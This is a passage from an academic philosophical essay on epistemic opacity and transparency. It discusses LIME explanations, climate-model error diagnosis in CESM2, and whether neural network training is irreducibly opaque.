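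Explanations that pass such a test can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist texts, and it correctly classified about 94 percent of test texts from the same source. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training texts, nearly all of them atheist. On new web pages about religion, the classifier was right only 57 percent of the time. A version trained on cleaned-up data was less accurate on the original test (88.6 percent) but more accurate on the web pages (69 percent).

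In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only wolf photographs with snow and husky photographs without it. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students learned why they should not rely on the classifier without learning how the network processed an image.

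So LIME can show what a classifier has learned to rely on, provided someone checks the explanation against the classifier. Creel is right that this knowledge is worth having, but it would be clearer to call it knowledge of the system's behaviour in certain cases, and to keep the term "functional transparency" for knowledge of the algorithm.

### Opacity as a matter of degree

San Pedro and Beisbart treat opacity as something a process or method can have more or less of. San Pedro's example is a simple pendulum, which moves according to

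d²θ/dt² + (g/L) · sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle of the swing, L the length of the pendulum and g the strength of gravity. In general, he says, modellers have to solve this numerically. But for small swings sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the equation then has a simple solution,

θ(t) = θ₀ · cos(√(g/L) · t),

for a pendulum released from rest at the small angle θ₀. San Pedro concludes that modellers can use expert knowledge to turn an opaque process into a less opaque one, and sometimes into a transparent one.

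The small-swing formula is a local substitute, much like LIME's linear model. At 10 degrees, replacing sin θ with θ causes an error of about half a percent. At 90 degrees the error is 57 percent, so the formula doesn't help anyone follow a simulation of large swings. But the physicist knows the full equation and can work out where the simple one stops being accurate, whereas a LIME user has to find this out by trial. San Pedro also considers the objection that, in his own example, the opacity may only have moved from the computation into the experts' judgement. He leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity.

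Beisbart measures opacity by how difficult it is to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. He distinguishes three levels of explanation. Someone could explain a climate simulation's outcome by describing the computer's electrical states, its calculations, or the simulated climate as it develops from its starting state. He thinks people can realistically know only the last explanation. They know the starting state and the model's equations, and they can verify the program. But as the case of Susan showed, someone can know all this and still not understand the outcome.

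None of Creel's three kinds quite matches this last level. A scientist who asks why the simulated sea level rises usually wants to know about heat entering the simulated ocean, and may not care how the code is organized. Creel's scheme is better suited to people who build, repair and inspect programs.

Creel's three kinds are more useful than a scale, though, for deciding what to improve. A climate centre that knows only that its model is very opaque can't tell whether to untangle the code, test the hardware or investigate the data. The right choice also depends on who needs help. Creel observes that a step-by-step record of a diagnostic system would be useless to a doctor, though its engineers could use it to find some faults. Facchini and Termine go further in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* and hold that the meaning of "opacity" itself depends on the context and on the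 users and their purposes. More than one kind of transparency may also matter at once. Doboszewski and Elder think this is true of PRIMO, the black hole imaging method, where astronomers have to know the training data as well as the algorithm.

Creel does not explain how to find out whether an improvement has worked, and Beisbart's account is more useful for this. After a successful change, scientists should find it easier to say how the outcome would differ under other conditions. The husky experiment comes close to testing this, since a student who has noticed the role of snow can predict how the classifier will label a husky in a snowy field.

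His standard is awkward in one respect, because he measures the difficulty for average scientists who have just applied the method for the first time. If a centre's staff spend ten years learning how their model tends to behave, the model is no less opaque by his standard, though it is less opaque in San Pedro's sense, where the degree of opacity can depend on what a person knows at the time.

A single scale can also hide a change that makes a model more transparent in one way and less in another. Suppose the centre replaces its own tangled ocean code with a well-documented commercial package whose code nobody can inspect. The staff can now say which algorithm the ocean module uses, but can no longer find out how the code implements it. If the two effects are about equally large, the model is as opaque as before on Beisbart's scale, although the staff can now answer different questions about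 it.

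## Whether an unreachable transparency should still be pursued

Creel offers her three kinds of transparency as an alternative to giving up on transparency. She thinks Humphreys, Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that scientists should stop seeking full transparency because it is sometimes impossible. As it stands, this would be a poor argument. By the same reasoning, doctors should stop treating patients because they cannot prevent every death.

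### What the argument needs

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans cannot make some complex computations fully transparent.
2. People should not pursue a goal that they cannot reach.
3. Nothing short of full transparency is worth pursuing.
4. Therefore, people should not pursue transparency in these computations.

Creel accepts that full transparency is often impossible, but she thinks partial transparency is still worth having. Newman, who blames opacity on poor engineering, would dispute that full transparency is often impossible.

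The second premise resembles the principle that "ought" implies "can", but it is stronger. Nobody has a duty to complete an impossible task, but people may still have reason to attempt it, because the attempt may produce something useful. Anyone who argues for the conclusion therefore has to defend both the second and third premises. Humphreys, Lenhard and Winsberg defend neither in the passages that Creel quotes against them.

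### Humphreys on abandoning an insistence

The line from Humphreys comes just after he imagines slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step. He infers that the need for speed causes the opacity. Since humans cannot get around this need, he writes, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". Creel ends the quotation there, but Durán, in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, also quotes the next sentence, where Humphreys says that a replacement for this insistence would need a long work of its own, "but the prospects for success are not hopeless".

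To insist on something is to refuse to accept anything without it. A museum that stops insisting on a complete ownership record for every painting may still employ people to trace past owners. On this reading, Humphreys only stops requiring that a computation be transparent before scientists may use it. Creel attributes a stronger view to him when she writes in her conclusion that he and the others think "we must abandon transparency as an epistemic aim for complex systems".

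She has some grounds for this. On the same page Humphreys recommends improving models by trial and error while treating the connection between the equations and their solutions "as a black box". But he seems to have a limited black box in mind. He describes a researcher who has excellent reasons for choosing a family of models, but who can find the right parameter values only by testing and doesn't know why they work.

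*Epistemic Opacity and Epistemic Inaccessibility*, a later paper whose opening Durán reproduces, is apparently also by Humphreys. It returns to the two definitions of 2009 and argues that the way some deep neural networks represent things is an important source of their opacity. The author plans to end with "some ways in which opacity can be ameliorated", and so seems not to have given up on transparency.

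### What Lenhard and Winsberg called impossible

Creel quotes the phrase "it is impossible … by any method" from the second page of *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*. Her quotation omits some words and doesn't include what is impossible. She supplies this herself, as gaining "the form of transparency they identify" in some complex climate models. That form is analytic understanding, which is knowledge of each sub-model's contribution. Modellers could lack it and still know a good deal about how their model works. Creel's sentence then continues in her own words, "so we ought not to seek it".

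Other passages that O'Loughlin quotes from the paper are a little milder. Lenhard and Winsberg call analytic understanding an "ideal" and say that holism has "profoundly impeded" it. They also accept that modellers tracked down some errors, which O'Loughlin thinks contradicts the claim of impossibility. There is no contradiction if they meant only that nobody can divide all the credit and blame among the sub-models, since modellers could still trace particular errors. However, they also write that a systematic cause pushes analytic understanding "out of reach", and O'Loughlin and others read them as saying that nobody will ever know where a climate model's successes and failures come from. Even on that reading, they predict failure but do not advise anyone to stop trying.

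Lenhard's later work is more cautious. In *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), he calls parameterization, tuning and kludging inevitable only "to a certain extent". Some climate scientists, including Isaac Held and Sandrine Bony, hope to understand large models by building them up from smaller ones that people already understand. Lenhard has since said that this approach's prospects are not yet clear, partly because modularity tends to erode. He evidently doubts it will work but has not ruled it out.

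Creel's opponents were therefore less pessimistic than she suggests. Some disagreement remains, because Humphreys would let scientists use a computation that nobody can make transparent, while Creel wants them to keep trying to make it more transparent. Both could be right, and whether the effort is worthwhile depends on what transparency is useful for.

### The demand for transparency

Creel begins with the people who want transparency. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider want to check the algorithms that discard their data. Computer scientists had published more than 20,000 papers on transparency and related topics by the time she wrote. Doctors often refuse to use diagnostic systems that give no reasons, even when those systems have reduced errors. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, includes what she calls a "right to explanation" for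 people affected by automated decisions.

Scientists are still interested in transparency. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, want models that physicists can interpret, so that they can trust the results, find errors and learn new concepts. But they acknowledge that researchers use "interpretable" in many different senses, so people who ask for interpretable models may want different things.

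The demand for transparency doesn't show that it can be achieved, just as centuries of attempts to build perpetual motion machines didn't show that they were possible. People who ask for transparency may also want something else. A doctor who asks why a system diagnosed flu may want to know whether it works for patients like hers, and its record with such patients would tell her more than a list of symptoms. If she only wanted reassurance, a plausible but false explanation would serve just as well as a true one. Creel seems aware of this, since she argues separately that people are *right* to want transparency.

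The legal demand for transparency is different because a government can forbid using a system to make decisions that nobody can explain. Humphreys was writing about computational science, and his argument doesn't require a court to accept an unexplainable score.

### Whether explanations need access to the parts

One of Creel's two reasons for thinking that the demand for transparency is justified concerns explanation. On some leading accounts, scientists explain something by describing its mechanism. She quotes Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Someone who knows only a system's inputs and outputs cannot give such an explanation.

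But many good explanations do not describe a mechanism. Königsberg once had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler explained why in the eighteenth century. A walker who passes through an area uses two bridges, one to enter and one to leave, so only the areas where she starts and finishes can have an odd number of bridges. Königsberg's four areas had 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges, all odd numbers, so the walk is impossible. Creel allows for such cases by speaking only of "some" accounts.

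A more serious problem is that explaining a model does not necessarily explain the world. To explain mechanistically how a protein folds, a biologist has to know the parts of the protein. Knowing the parts of a neural network that predicts its shape helps only if they correspond to something in the protein, or if she can learn about the protein from them in some other way. The ocean module in a climate simulation at least stands for the ocean, but nobody designed the units of a trained network to stand for anything in particular. Creel's argument therefore works well for explaining a program's behaviour, but explaining a natural phenomenon also requires showing how the program's parts bear on it.

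### Finding artifacts

Creel's better reason is that transparency helps people find artifacts, which are results caused by a fault in the program, machine or data. Often nobody can check a computation without another computation, so looking inside may be the best check available. Programmers have used diagrams of running programs to find bugs since at least the 1960s.

People can find artifacts without transparency. The astronomers who imaged Sagittarius A* did so by comparing several methods, without having to explain each algorithm. But comparison fails if all the methods share a fault, and it shows only that something is wrong, not where the fault is. Transparency is most valuable where there is no independent method, or where people need to correct a result as well as reject it.

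Durán objects to using transparency to show that a result is correct. Suppose a doctor doubts a program's diagnosis, and an engineer gives her a second program that explains the first. She can ask why she should trust the second program, and a third would raise the same question. The engineer could stop this regress with a program simple enough to read. But Durán thinks the justification then becomes circular, because the evidence for the diagnosis comes from the algorithm that made it.

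Durán borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that matter most for a given label. The same photograph of a husky can be mapped for the label "husky" and for the label "transverse flute". According to Durán, the maps support the first label no more than the second. Someone who already knows what a husky looks like will use that knowledge, not the maps, to reject "transverse flute".

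The regress affects Durán and Formanek's account as well as transparency, since they could not say where their own chain of reliable tests ends. The circularity is a stronger objection, but it mainly affects attempts to prove a result right. In the husky experiment, LIME's explanations gave the students a reason to distrust the classifier. Most of them had not thought of snow before they saw the explanations, which counts against a reply Durán could make, that their distrust really came from their knowledge of wolves. Transparency seems better at giving people reasons to distrust a result than at proving one correct, and such reasons are mostly what they need to find artifacts.

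### How the purpose of a model matters

The philosopher Hajo Greif offers "a qualified defence of epistemic opacity" in computer modelling. He thinks that how transparent a model needs to be depends mostly on what people want to do with it. He also thinks that making an algorithm easier to follow often doesn't help, because people may still not know how the model relates to the world.

In 1950 the economist Bill Phillips presented a machine in which coloured water ran through tanks and pipes to represent money moving through an economy. A student could see what each tank stood for and open a valve to watch the effect. Monte Carlo methods, by contrast, approximate an answer by drawing many random samples. Physicists first used them on computers to study nuclear weapons, but statisticians use them for unrelated problems, so someone could follow every step of such a program and still not know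 whether it modelled a nuclear weapon.

Greif compares two kinds of computer model. Neuroscientists build predictive processing models to explain how the brain might work, on the hypothesis that it constantly predicts its own sensory input. These models are useful only if people can say which parts correspond to which processes in the brain. Engineers build most deep neural networks to perform a task, such as recognizing objects or playing Go. If the network performs well, its users may not need any such correspondence.

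This is a good reason not to demand the same transparency everywhere, but people often use models for purposes their designers did not intend. The pneumonia system, for instance, could predict deaths well even if its engineers did not know why patients with asthma survived. A hospital would have to know why before using the predictions to send anyone home. If designers provide only the transparency needed for the original purpose, later users may be unable to check whether the model suits theirs.

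### Approaching an ideal that nobody can reach

The goal of reaching absolute zero has guided useful work in physics for more than a century, even though physicists cannot cool anything to it in a finite number of steps. In 1995 they cooled a gas of atoms to less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero and produced a new state of matter, the Bose–Einstein condensate.

A colder gas is always closer to the goal because temperature is a single scale. Transparency has several dimensions, and a gain in one can obscure something in another. Creel herself says that LIME "wraps an ersatz explanation around the true functioning of the program". LIME gives people reasons they can understand but obscures how the program decides.

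A partial explanation can even be worse than none. Suppose a bank's program adds 5 points to an applicant's credit score for each extra £1,000 of income and takes off 4 points for each extra £1,000 of debt. Suppose also that applicants who earn £1,000 more typically owe £1,500 more. Their score then changes by

5 − (4 × 1.5) = −1,

so applicants with higher incomes typically get lower scores. An official who learns only that income has the largest weight, and that it counts in the applicant's favour, will expect the opposite. If she had simply looked at past applications and scores, she would have made the right prediction. What she learned about the program is true, but it misleads her because she doesn't know about the debts.

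Transparency can also cost accuracy. Imagine that a hospital has to choose between an opaque network that diagnoses 95 percent of patients correctly and a readable model that manages 93 percent. Among 10,000 patients, the readable model makes 200 more mistakes. But the network may have learned a shortcut that fails in this hospital, which would reduce its accuracy to 80 percent and give the readable model an advantage of 1,300 patients. If p is the probability of such a shortcut, the readable model is the better choice on average when

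1,300p > 200(1 − p),

which means when p is greater than about 13 percent. If the hospital could cheaply test the network on its own patients first, it might find the shortcut that way and would have less reason to accept the loss of accuracy. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether anyone could ever make the network fully transparent.

Sometimes scientists can avoid the choice by using more than one model. *The strategy of model building in climate science* describes a trade-off between realistic models that predict well and simple, idealized ones that people can understand, and supports using different kinds together. Scientists might use a simple model to understand why the planet warms and a large one to estimate regional rainfall. But the simple model explains the large one's behaviour only if both models behave that way for the same reasons. Scientists have to check this, which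 may be hard if the large model is very opaque.

### Seeing, knowing and governing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the ideal of transparency in *Seeing without knowing*. They argue that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Creel cites their article for the history of debugging diagrams, but they mainly warn against expecting too much from transparency. They list ten limitations of the ideal and doubt that opening a black box would ever be enough.

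Creel can agree with them that seeing something is not the same as knowing it. The kinds of transparency she describes are kinds of knowledge, so publishing a program's code would not by itself provide them.

Creel says much less about governing. A defendant might learn exactly how a court's program calculated his risk score, and why the police made more arrests in his neighbourhood than elsewhere. He would have all the transparency she describes, and it might help him argue his case. But unless he can appeal and a judge can set the score aside, the court may still use the score to decide whether he gets bail.

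## Whether errors in climate models can be traced to their parts

If Lenhard and Winsberg are right, climate scientists will keep failing to trace their models' errors to particular sub-models. In 2023 O'Loughlin replied that scientists often succeed, and that philosophers would learn more by studying how they do it than by arguing about whether it is possible.

### O'Loughlin's three charges

O'Loughlin's weakest charge is that Lenhard and Winsberg contradict themselves by admitting that modellers traced some errors. He also complains that they leave "analytic understanding" unclear. They never describe a case in which modellers had it, so a reader can't tell what a successful diagnosis would look like.

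His most serious charge is that they argue from features of a single model, such as its kludges, but take all their examples of failure from projects that compared many models, which is hard for other reasons. The thirty-one models in AMIP differed in resolution, parameterizations and tuning all at once, and nobody had planned the differences. Each team knew how it had tuned its own model but little about how the others had tuned theirs. Observations were also scarce, so scientists could not always check for the other effects a suspected fault should have had. Even if every team had understood its own model perfectly, many of the differences might have remained unexplained.

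Smaller-scale comparisons were more successful. In 1983 James Hansen's group at NASA recorded how each change to the physics altered the results as they turned their "model I" into "model II". But the models of 1983 were much simpler, so this history fits Lenhard and Winsberg's explanation as well as O'Loughlin's. He accepts that either explanation could account for AMIP's failures. His criticism therefore weakens their evidence but does not show that they are wrong. To show that, he needs cases in which errors were successfully traced to parts of a model.

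### Diagnoses from model comparisons

AMIP led to 26 sub-projects that looked for the sources of errors, and O'Loughlin reports that several found some. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues used the results of fifteen atmospheric models to calculate how much heat the ocean would have to carry from the tropics towards the poles. In some models the heat flowed north through much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong way. Earlier work had shown that models differed on clouds, so the team suspected that clouds were the cause. They replaced the models' figures for how clouds affect radiation with figures from observations, and the heat in the Southern Hemisphere no longer flowed north.

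The team tested their suspicion by making the correction, so their explanation is more than plausible. But they learned only that the models got the effect of clouds wrong. They did not examine each of the fifteen models to find out what was wrong with its cloud scheme.

In a 1997 study, Sengupta and Boyle compared four climate models that had started from the same code, using a statistical technique that reduces a large set of maps to a few main patterns. The three models that shared a convection scheme, the sub-model for rising humid air, did not group together, although they had seemed likely to make similar errors. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more.

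Pitari and colleagues (2014) studied what would happen if people sprayed sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to cool the planet. They compared only four models and described each in detail. One model showed more cooling high above the poles than the others, and it was the only one that left out the chemical reactions on the surfaces of the sulphate particles. These reactions reduce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone at those heights. Without the reactions, the model lost more ozone, so the air absorbed less sunlight and cooled more. In this case the scientists could identify the missing part and explain how its absence led to the error.

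### The model runs at NCAR

O'Loughlin concentrates on comparisons of several models, but he also briefly discusses how scientists diagnosed an error in a single model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). By his account, they ran the model nearly 300 times to find out why its surface temperatures were too high when it used new emissions data, and concluded that its cloud components were the "primary cause". The data included greenhouse gases and aerosols, small particles that mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter.

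His source, Mayernik's *Credibility via Coupling* (2021), describes the episode a little differently. The team made the nearly 300 runs throughout the new model's development, not just for this diagnosis. Mayernik also doesn't say that the model was too warm, only that many runs failed to follow the observed temperature rise of the twentieth century.

The team began the diagnosis by running the model with each of two sets of aerosol emissions, one prepared for the fifth phase of CMIP and one for the sixth, and got different temperature trends. They traced the difference mainly to the model's cloud components, which respond to aerosols because cloud droplets form on the particles.

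But the team still did not know whether the model, the new emissions data, or both were wrong. At one point, a version of the model matched the observed temperatures with the old emissions data but not with the new. The new data did contain mistakes, and the suppliers had to reissue them twice, once to restore figures lost in distribution and once to correct errors that users, including the NCAR group, had found. When no one found further errors in the data, the team kept changing the model until it gave an acceptable trend with them.

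The team successfully traced the new data's large effect to one part of the model, but they had not shown that the model's clouds were at fault. Like Duhem's astronomer, who has to choose between her theory and her telescope, they had to choose between the model and the data. They changed the model partly because they could find nothing more to correct in the data.

### A climate sensitivity above 5 °C

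Once the new model, CESM2, followed the twentieth century well enough, the team calculated its climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A doubling traps roughly 3.7 extra watts per square metre, and the planet warms until it gets rid of the same amount. If each degree of warming lets it shed λ more watts per square metre, the sensitivity is about

3.7 ÷ λ.

Clouds matter because they change λ. If bright clouds thin as the planet warms, more sunlight comes in, so λ is smaller and the planet has to warm further.

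Danabasoglu, Lamarque and colleagues (2020), in *The Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)*, report a climate sensitivity of 5.1 to 5.3 °C for the new model. The best estimates at the time ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 °C. *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* counted eight models in the sixth phase of CMIP with values above 5 °C.

Part of the increase came from the earlier repair. Gettelman, Hannay and colleagues (2019) report in *High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)* that the changes that made the model less sensitive to aerosols also altered how its clouds respond to warming. Lenhard and Winsberg would expect this sort of side effect. The model still matched the present climate very well, so its developers could not dismiss the high climate sensitivity. They wrote that the possibility of its being right scared them more than the possibility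 of its being wrong.

*Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* reports a test of CESM2 under the ice age conditions of the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago, when carbon dioxide was low and ice sheets covered much of the northern continents. The model cooled by more than 11 °C, which was more than its previous version had cooled and more than the evidence from that time indicates.

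Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022), in *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, then replaced the new cloud schemes one at a time with those of the older version and repeated the ice-age simulation. They also examined the schemes' physics and numerical methods. In the end they removed an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals in clouds and shortened the time step for calculating how droplets and crystals form and grow. With these changes, the climate sensitivity fell to 3.9 °C, and the model simulated both the ice age and the modern climate realistically.

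The limit on ice crystals matters because cold clouds often contain both ice and liquid water, and liquid droplets reflect more sunlight. When such a cloud warms, liquid replaces some of its ice, so the cloud gets brighter and reduces further warming. This effect is weaker in a model that starts with too little ice. Removing the limit gave the clouds more ice, and their response to warming then added less to the temperature rise.

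Scientists thus traced a surprising result from a whole climate model to a specific limit in its cloud code and a specific time step. But Duffy, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Is the High ECS in CESM2 Degrading Transient Climate Change Projections*, write only that the high sensitivity "may be partially attributable" to the limit.

### Castillo Brache on repairs that depend on other parts

In *Fixing high ECS models*, the philosopher L. A. Castillo Brache uses the same model to ask what such tests achieve if its parts are as entangled as Lenhard and Winsberg believe. Scientists had concluded from tests on individual parts that more realistic clouds were the likely reason for the high ECS values in many models. Castillo Brache finds this puzzling, since a more realistic part shouldn't make the whole less realistic. The old, less realistic clouds may have compensated for a fault elsewhere.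 The limit on ice crystals in CESM2 suggests another possible explanation, that a scheme can be better in most respects and still contain a mistake.

Castillo Brache also warns that a repair to the clouds may work only because of compensating factors elsewhere, such as the strength of the aerosols' cooling effect. To see how, ignore the slow warming of the oceans and suppose that

warming = s × (G − A),

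where s is the warming per watt, G the heating from greenhouse gases and A the cooling from aerosols. With G = 2.6, a model with s = 0.5 and A = 0.6 gives 1 °C of warming. So does a model with s = 1 and A = 1.6. The record of past temperatures cannot decide between them. But if G later rises to 4 and the aerosols disappear, one model gives 2 °C and the other 4 °C.

The NCAR team had adjusted their model's response to aerosols to fit the twentieth century, so this danger applied to their model. The ice age was a useful test because the main influences on the climate were different then, so the same two errors would be less likely to cancel. Castillo Brache concludes that one-by-one tests "can go a long way towards addressing holism" but have limits.

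### Whether a "primary cause" is enough

Lenhard and Winsberg could still answer that none of this amounts to analytic understanding. When scientists call a model's representation of clouds the primary cause of an error, they have found only that changing the representation changes the result while the rest of the model stays the same. The same representation might cause no error in another model. The scientists also have not shown that it accounts for any particular share of the error.

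This is their best available answer, and it is correct but limited. Ordinary causal claims are also relative to a background. An investigator who says that faulty wiring caused a fire does not deny that the fire needed oxygen, and she does not need to say what percentage of the fire the wiring caused. Her finding is useful because the owner can replace the wiring. Likewise, the NCAR scientists could remove the limit on ice crystals.

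But as O'Loughlin objected, the same answer could be given to any diagnosis. He adds that "definitive" is the wrong standard, since nothing in science is guaranteed. The thesis may be only that an error cannot be divided uniquely among interacting parts. That is true, but it follows from arithmetic, would hold for any system with interacting parts, and gives no reason to expect that modellers will fail to find and repair errors. If the thesis is instead that they will fail, it is a claim about climate science that evidence can test, and the cases above count against it.

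There is a more interesting version, on which the parts of climate models interact so strongly that a diagnosis made in one setting seldom holds in another. Scientists could test this too. For the two changes that Zhu and colleagues made, four runs would be enough to show whether the effects simply add up (one with neither change, one with each alone and one with both). For twenty sub-models, each with an older version to swap in, modellers could measure every single effect and every effect of a pair with

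1 + 20 + 190 = 211 runs.

That is fewer runs than the NCAR team made while developing CESM2. These runs would miss effects that appear only when three or more parts change together, and each would have to be long enough to distinguish a real effect from chance variation. But if the parts in each pair interacted only weakly, the holist would have much less reason to doubt that errors can be traced to individual parts.

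Sometimes the shares also depend on what scientists choose to measure. Suppose λ is 1.2, which gives a sensitivity of 3.1 °C, and two faults each lower λ by 0.25. Adding one fault raises the sensitivity to 3.9 °C, and adding the other raises it to 5.3 °C. Whichever fault is added first seems to contribute 0.8 °C and the other 1.4 °C, but measured in λ, each contributes 0.25 in either order.

Climate scientists use this in feedback analysis, where they divide λ into approximate contributions from clouds, water vapour, snow and ice, and so on. This divides λ by physical process rather than by sub-model. The aerosol, convection and land schemes can all affect the clouds, so a scientist who has measured the contribution of clouds may still have to search several parts of the program for its source.

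### A record of past errors

O'Loughlin collects from his cases the methods that scientists use to trace errors. They reason from known physics, rerun the model with small changes, reduce the output to its main patterns, and draw on what they know of how a particular scheme has behaved before. Where they can, they correct the suspected fault and see whether the error goes away. He thinks this shows that modellers have a working knowledge of their models that they seldom write down.

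He proposes that they write more of it down in an "error repertoire", an idea he adapts from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. It would list errors that modellers have met, where each came from, how they noticed it and what they did about it. It would also contain guidelines for different situations, such as working on a single model or comparing many. Before looking at the results, scientists would state which errors they expected and from which sub-models. A prediction made in advance is a better test, because it is easy to think of an explanation for an error after seeing it.

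The limit on ice crystals would be an obvious entry. Another centre whose model had a strangely high sensitivity could check its own cloud code for something similar, which would take far less time than starting from scratch. It might not find the same effect, since a scheme can behave differently in another model. O'Loughlin suggests beginning with three or four models and involving the people who built them. He concedes that the benefits might then be limited to those models, and that centres may not have the money or staff. When he presented the idea, a climate modeller asked whether such efforts should go to errors with clear solutions or to important ones that nobody knows how to fix.

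### Cleaner code, automatic tuning and learned components

The limit on ice crystals gives some support to Newman's view that good software construction can avoid the opacity altogether. The limit was one identifiable fault that the scientists could remove, and stricter review might have caught it before the model's release. O'Loughlin also notes that centres sometimes rewrite large parts of their code, so they are less bound by old decisions than Lenhard and Winsberg suggest.

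But tidier code would not have prevented the side effect of the aerosol repair. Real clouds form on aerosol particles, so any program that represents this process has to connect the two.

Automatic tuning could make errors harder to trace. A computer that adjusts parameters to minimize the whole model's error can produce cancelling errors like those of sub-models C and D, and it will do so faster and more thoroughly than a person tuning by hand. Modellers can reduce the danger by tuning the model to many different observations at once, since one wrong setting is less likely to fit them all.

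Modelers also have to remember what they tuned. Mauritsen and Roeckner described in 2020 how they had tuned the climate model MPI-ESM-1.2 to a sensitivity of about 3 °C. Because of this tuning, a reasonable sensitivity in that model is not evidence that its clouds are right. The NCAR team did not adjust CESM2's sensitivity directly, so its strange value could alert them to a problem.

Some researchers now replace parameterizations with neural networks, and how they train a network makes a large difference to how well errors can be traced. They can train it separately, for instance on a very detailed simulation of clouds, and then put it into the climate model. They can then test it against other detailed simulations before swapping it for the old scheme, as Zhu and colleagues did with theirs. Or they can train it inside the climate model, adjusting its weights until the whole model's output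 matches observations. The network may then learn to compensate for faults elsewhere in the model, such as in the ocean or the winds, and its thousands of weights give it far more ways to do this than a cloud scheme with two dozen adjustable numbers has. It may perform well in that model and badly in any other. Scientists also couldn't read through the network to find something like the limit on ice crystals.

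Programs that allow training inside the model can help diagnose errors, because the computer can work out how a small change in any parameter would affect the output without a separate run for each parameter. But these results hold only for small changes, and they can become useless in long simulations of a chaotic atmosphere.

Automatic tuning can also produce many versions of a model that fit the observations about equally well, which gives scientists a way to answer the holist. They could remove the limit on ice crystals from fifty such versions. If the sensitivity fell by about a degree in nearly all of them, it would matter little that each result depended on the rest of the model. If it fell in half of them and rose in the others, the diagnosis would hold only for CESM2 as its developers tuned it, and other centres would have little reason to rely on it.

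## Whether the opacity of neural networks can be removed in principle

Nobody can read a neural network's weights and find a mistake like the limit on ice crystals in CESM2. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that some of the opacity of networks is permanent. They do not all mean the same kind of opacity, and some of their arguments are much better than others.

### How a network learned and what it learned

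In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished two dimensions of opacity. One concerns how training "automatically alters the instantiated function in response to data", and the other what the network has learned from the data. Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl quote Boge in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* and make a similar distinction. They call it prediction opacity when people don't know which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, and learning opacity when people don't understand how the weights change during training. An example of learning opacity is grokking, where a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has memorized its training examples.

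People can overcome one kind of opacity without the other. A person can see that the unit with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 computes AND, whether a programmer set those numbers or training produced them. An engineer might also understand why training slowed down halfway through without knowing how the finished network recognizes a tumour.

Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of learning would also help with prediction opacity, and they are probably right. But an argument that learning is permanently opaque would not show that the finished network is too. William Harvey worked out how the heart pumps blood without knowing how organs evolve, which Darwin explained more than two centuries later.

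### Why training is hard to follow

Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time according to a rule. The state consists of all the weights, the rule is gradient descent, and the training data are the environment. They argue that training shares three properties with natural systems that are hard to understand, such as the weather.

The first is sensitivity to the starting point. Their illustration is a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next,

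xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ).

If x starts at 0.51, it is about 0.53 after ten generations, but if it starts at 0.52, it is about 0.996. For neural networks, Stein and Raidl are less concerned with the exact starting weights than with the distribution from which the computer randomly draws them. They cite an experiment in which a network learned with one distribution but not with another that differed in a single parameter. In a different experiment, the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points.

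Training also involves feedback. The change in each weight depends on the gradient, which depends on all the other weights, and that change alters the gradient for the next step. Stein and Raidl think this may be why researchers have struggled to find a useful theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers have to generalize from experiments instead, and some of their results have failed to replicate.

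The third property is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. A network may classify shapes better if it is trained on squares and circles before more varied rectangles and ellipses. Stein and Raidl also cite work by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who imperceptibly altered one training image. The retrained classifier classified 16 of 30 test images differently.

Engineers cannot remove these properties without fundamentally changing how networks learn, because a network that ignored its training data would learn nothing. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", and that the opacity is not due to a lack of access or the limits of human cognition.

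However, a network that is easy to understand can have all three properties. Take one with just two weights, which computes w₁ · w₂ · x, and train it to return its input unchanged. The product w₁w₂ should then be 1. With an input of 1 and a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², each step of gradient descent makes the changes

w₁ ← w₁ + η(1 − w₁w₂)w₂ and w₂ ← w₂ + η(1 − w₁w₂)w₁.

How much each weight changes depends on the other, so there is feedback. If the steps are small, weights that start at 0.11 and −0.10 both end up close to 1, while weights that start at 0.10 and −0.11 both end up close to −1. If they start at 0.10 and −0.10, both shrink towards 0 and the network never learns. The final weights also depend on the data, because a network trained to return −x would need weights whose product is −1.

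The outcome is still predictable from the starting weights. Adding the two formulas shows that every step multiplies the sum w₁ + w₂ by 1 + η(1 − w₁w₂). As long as w₁w₂ is below 1, the sum grows and keeps its sign, so its sign at the start decides the outcome. The two successful networks also compute the same function, since (−1) · (−1) = 1, even though training was sensitive to the starting weights.

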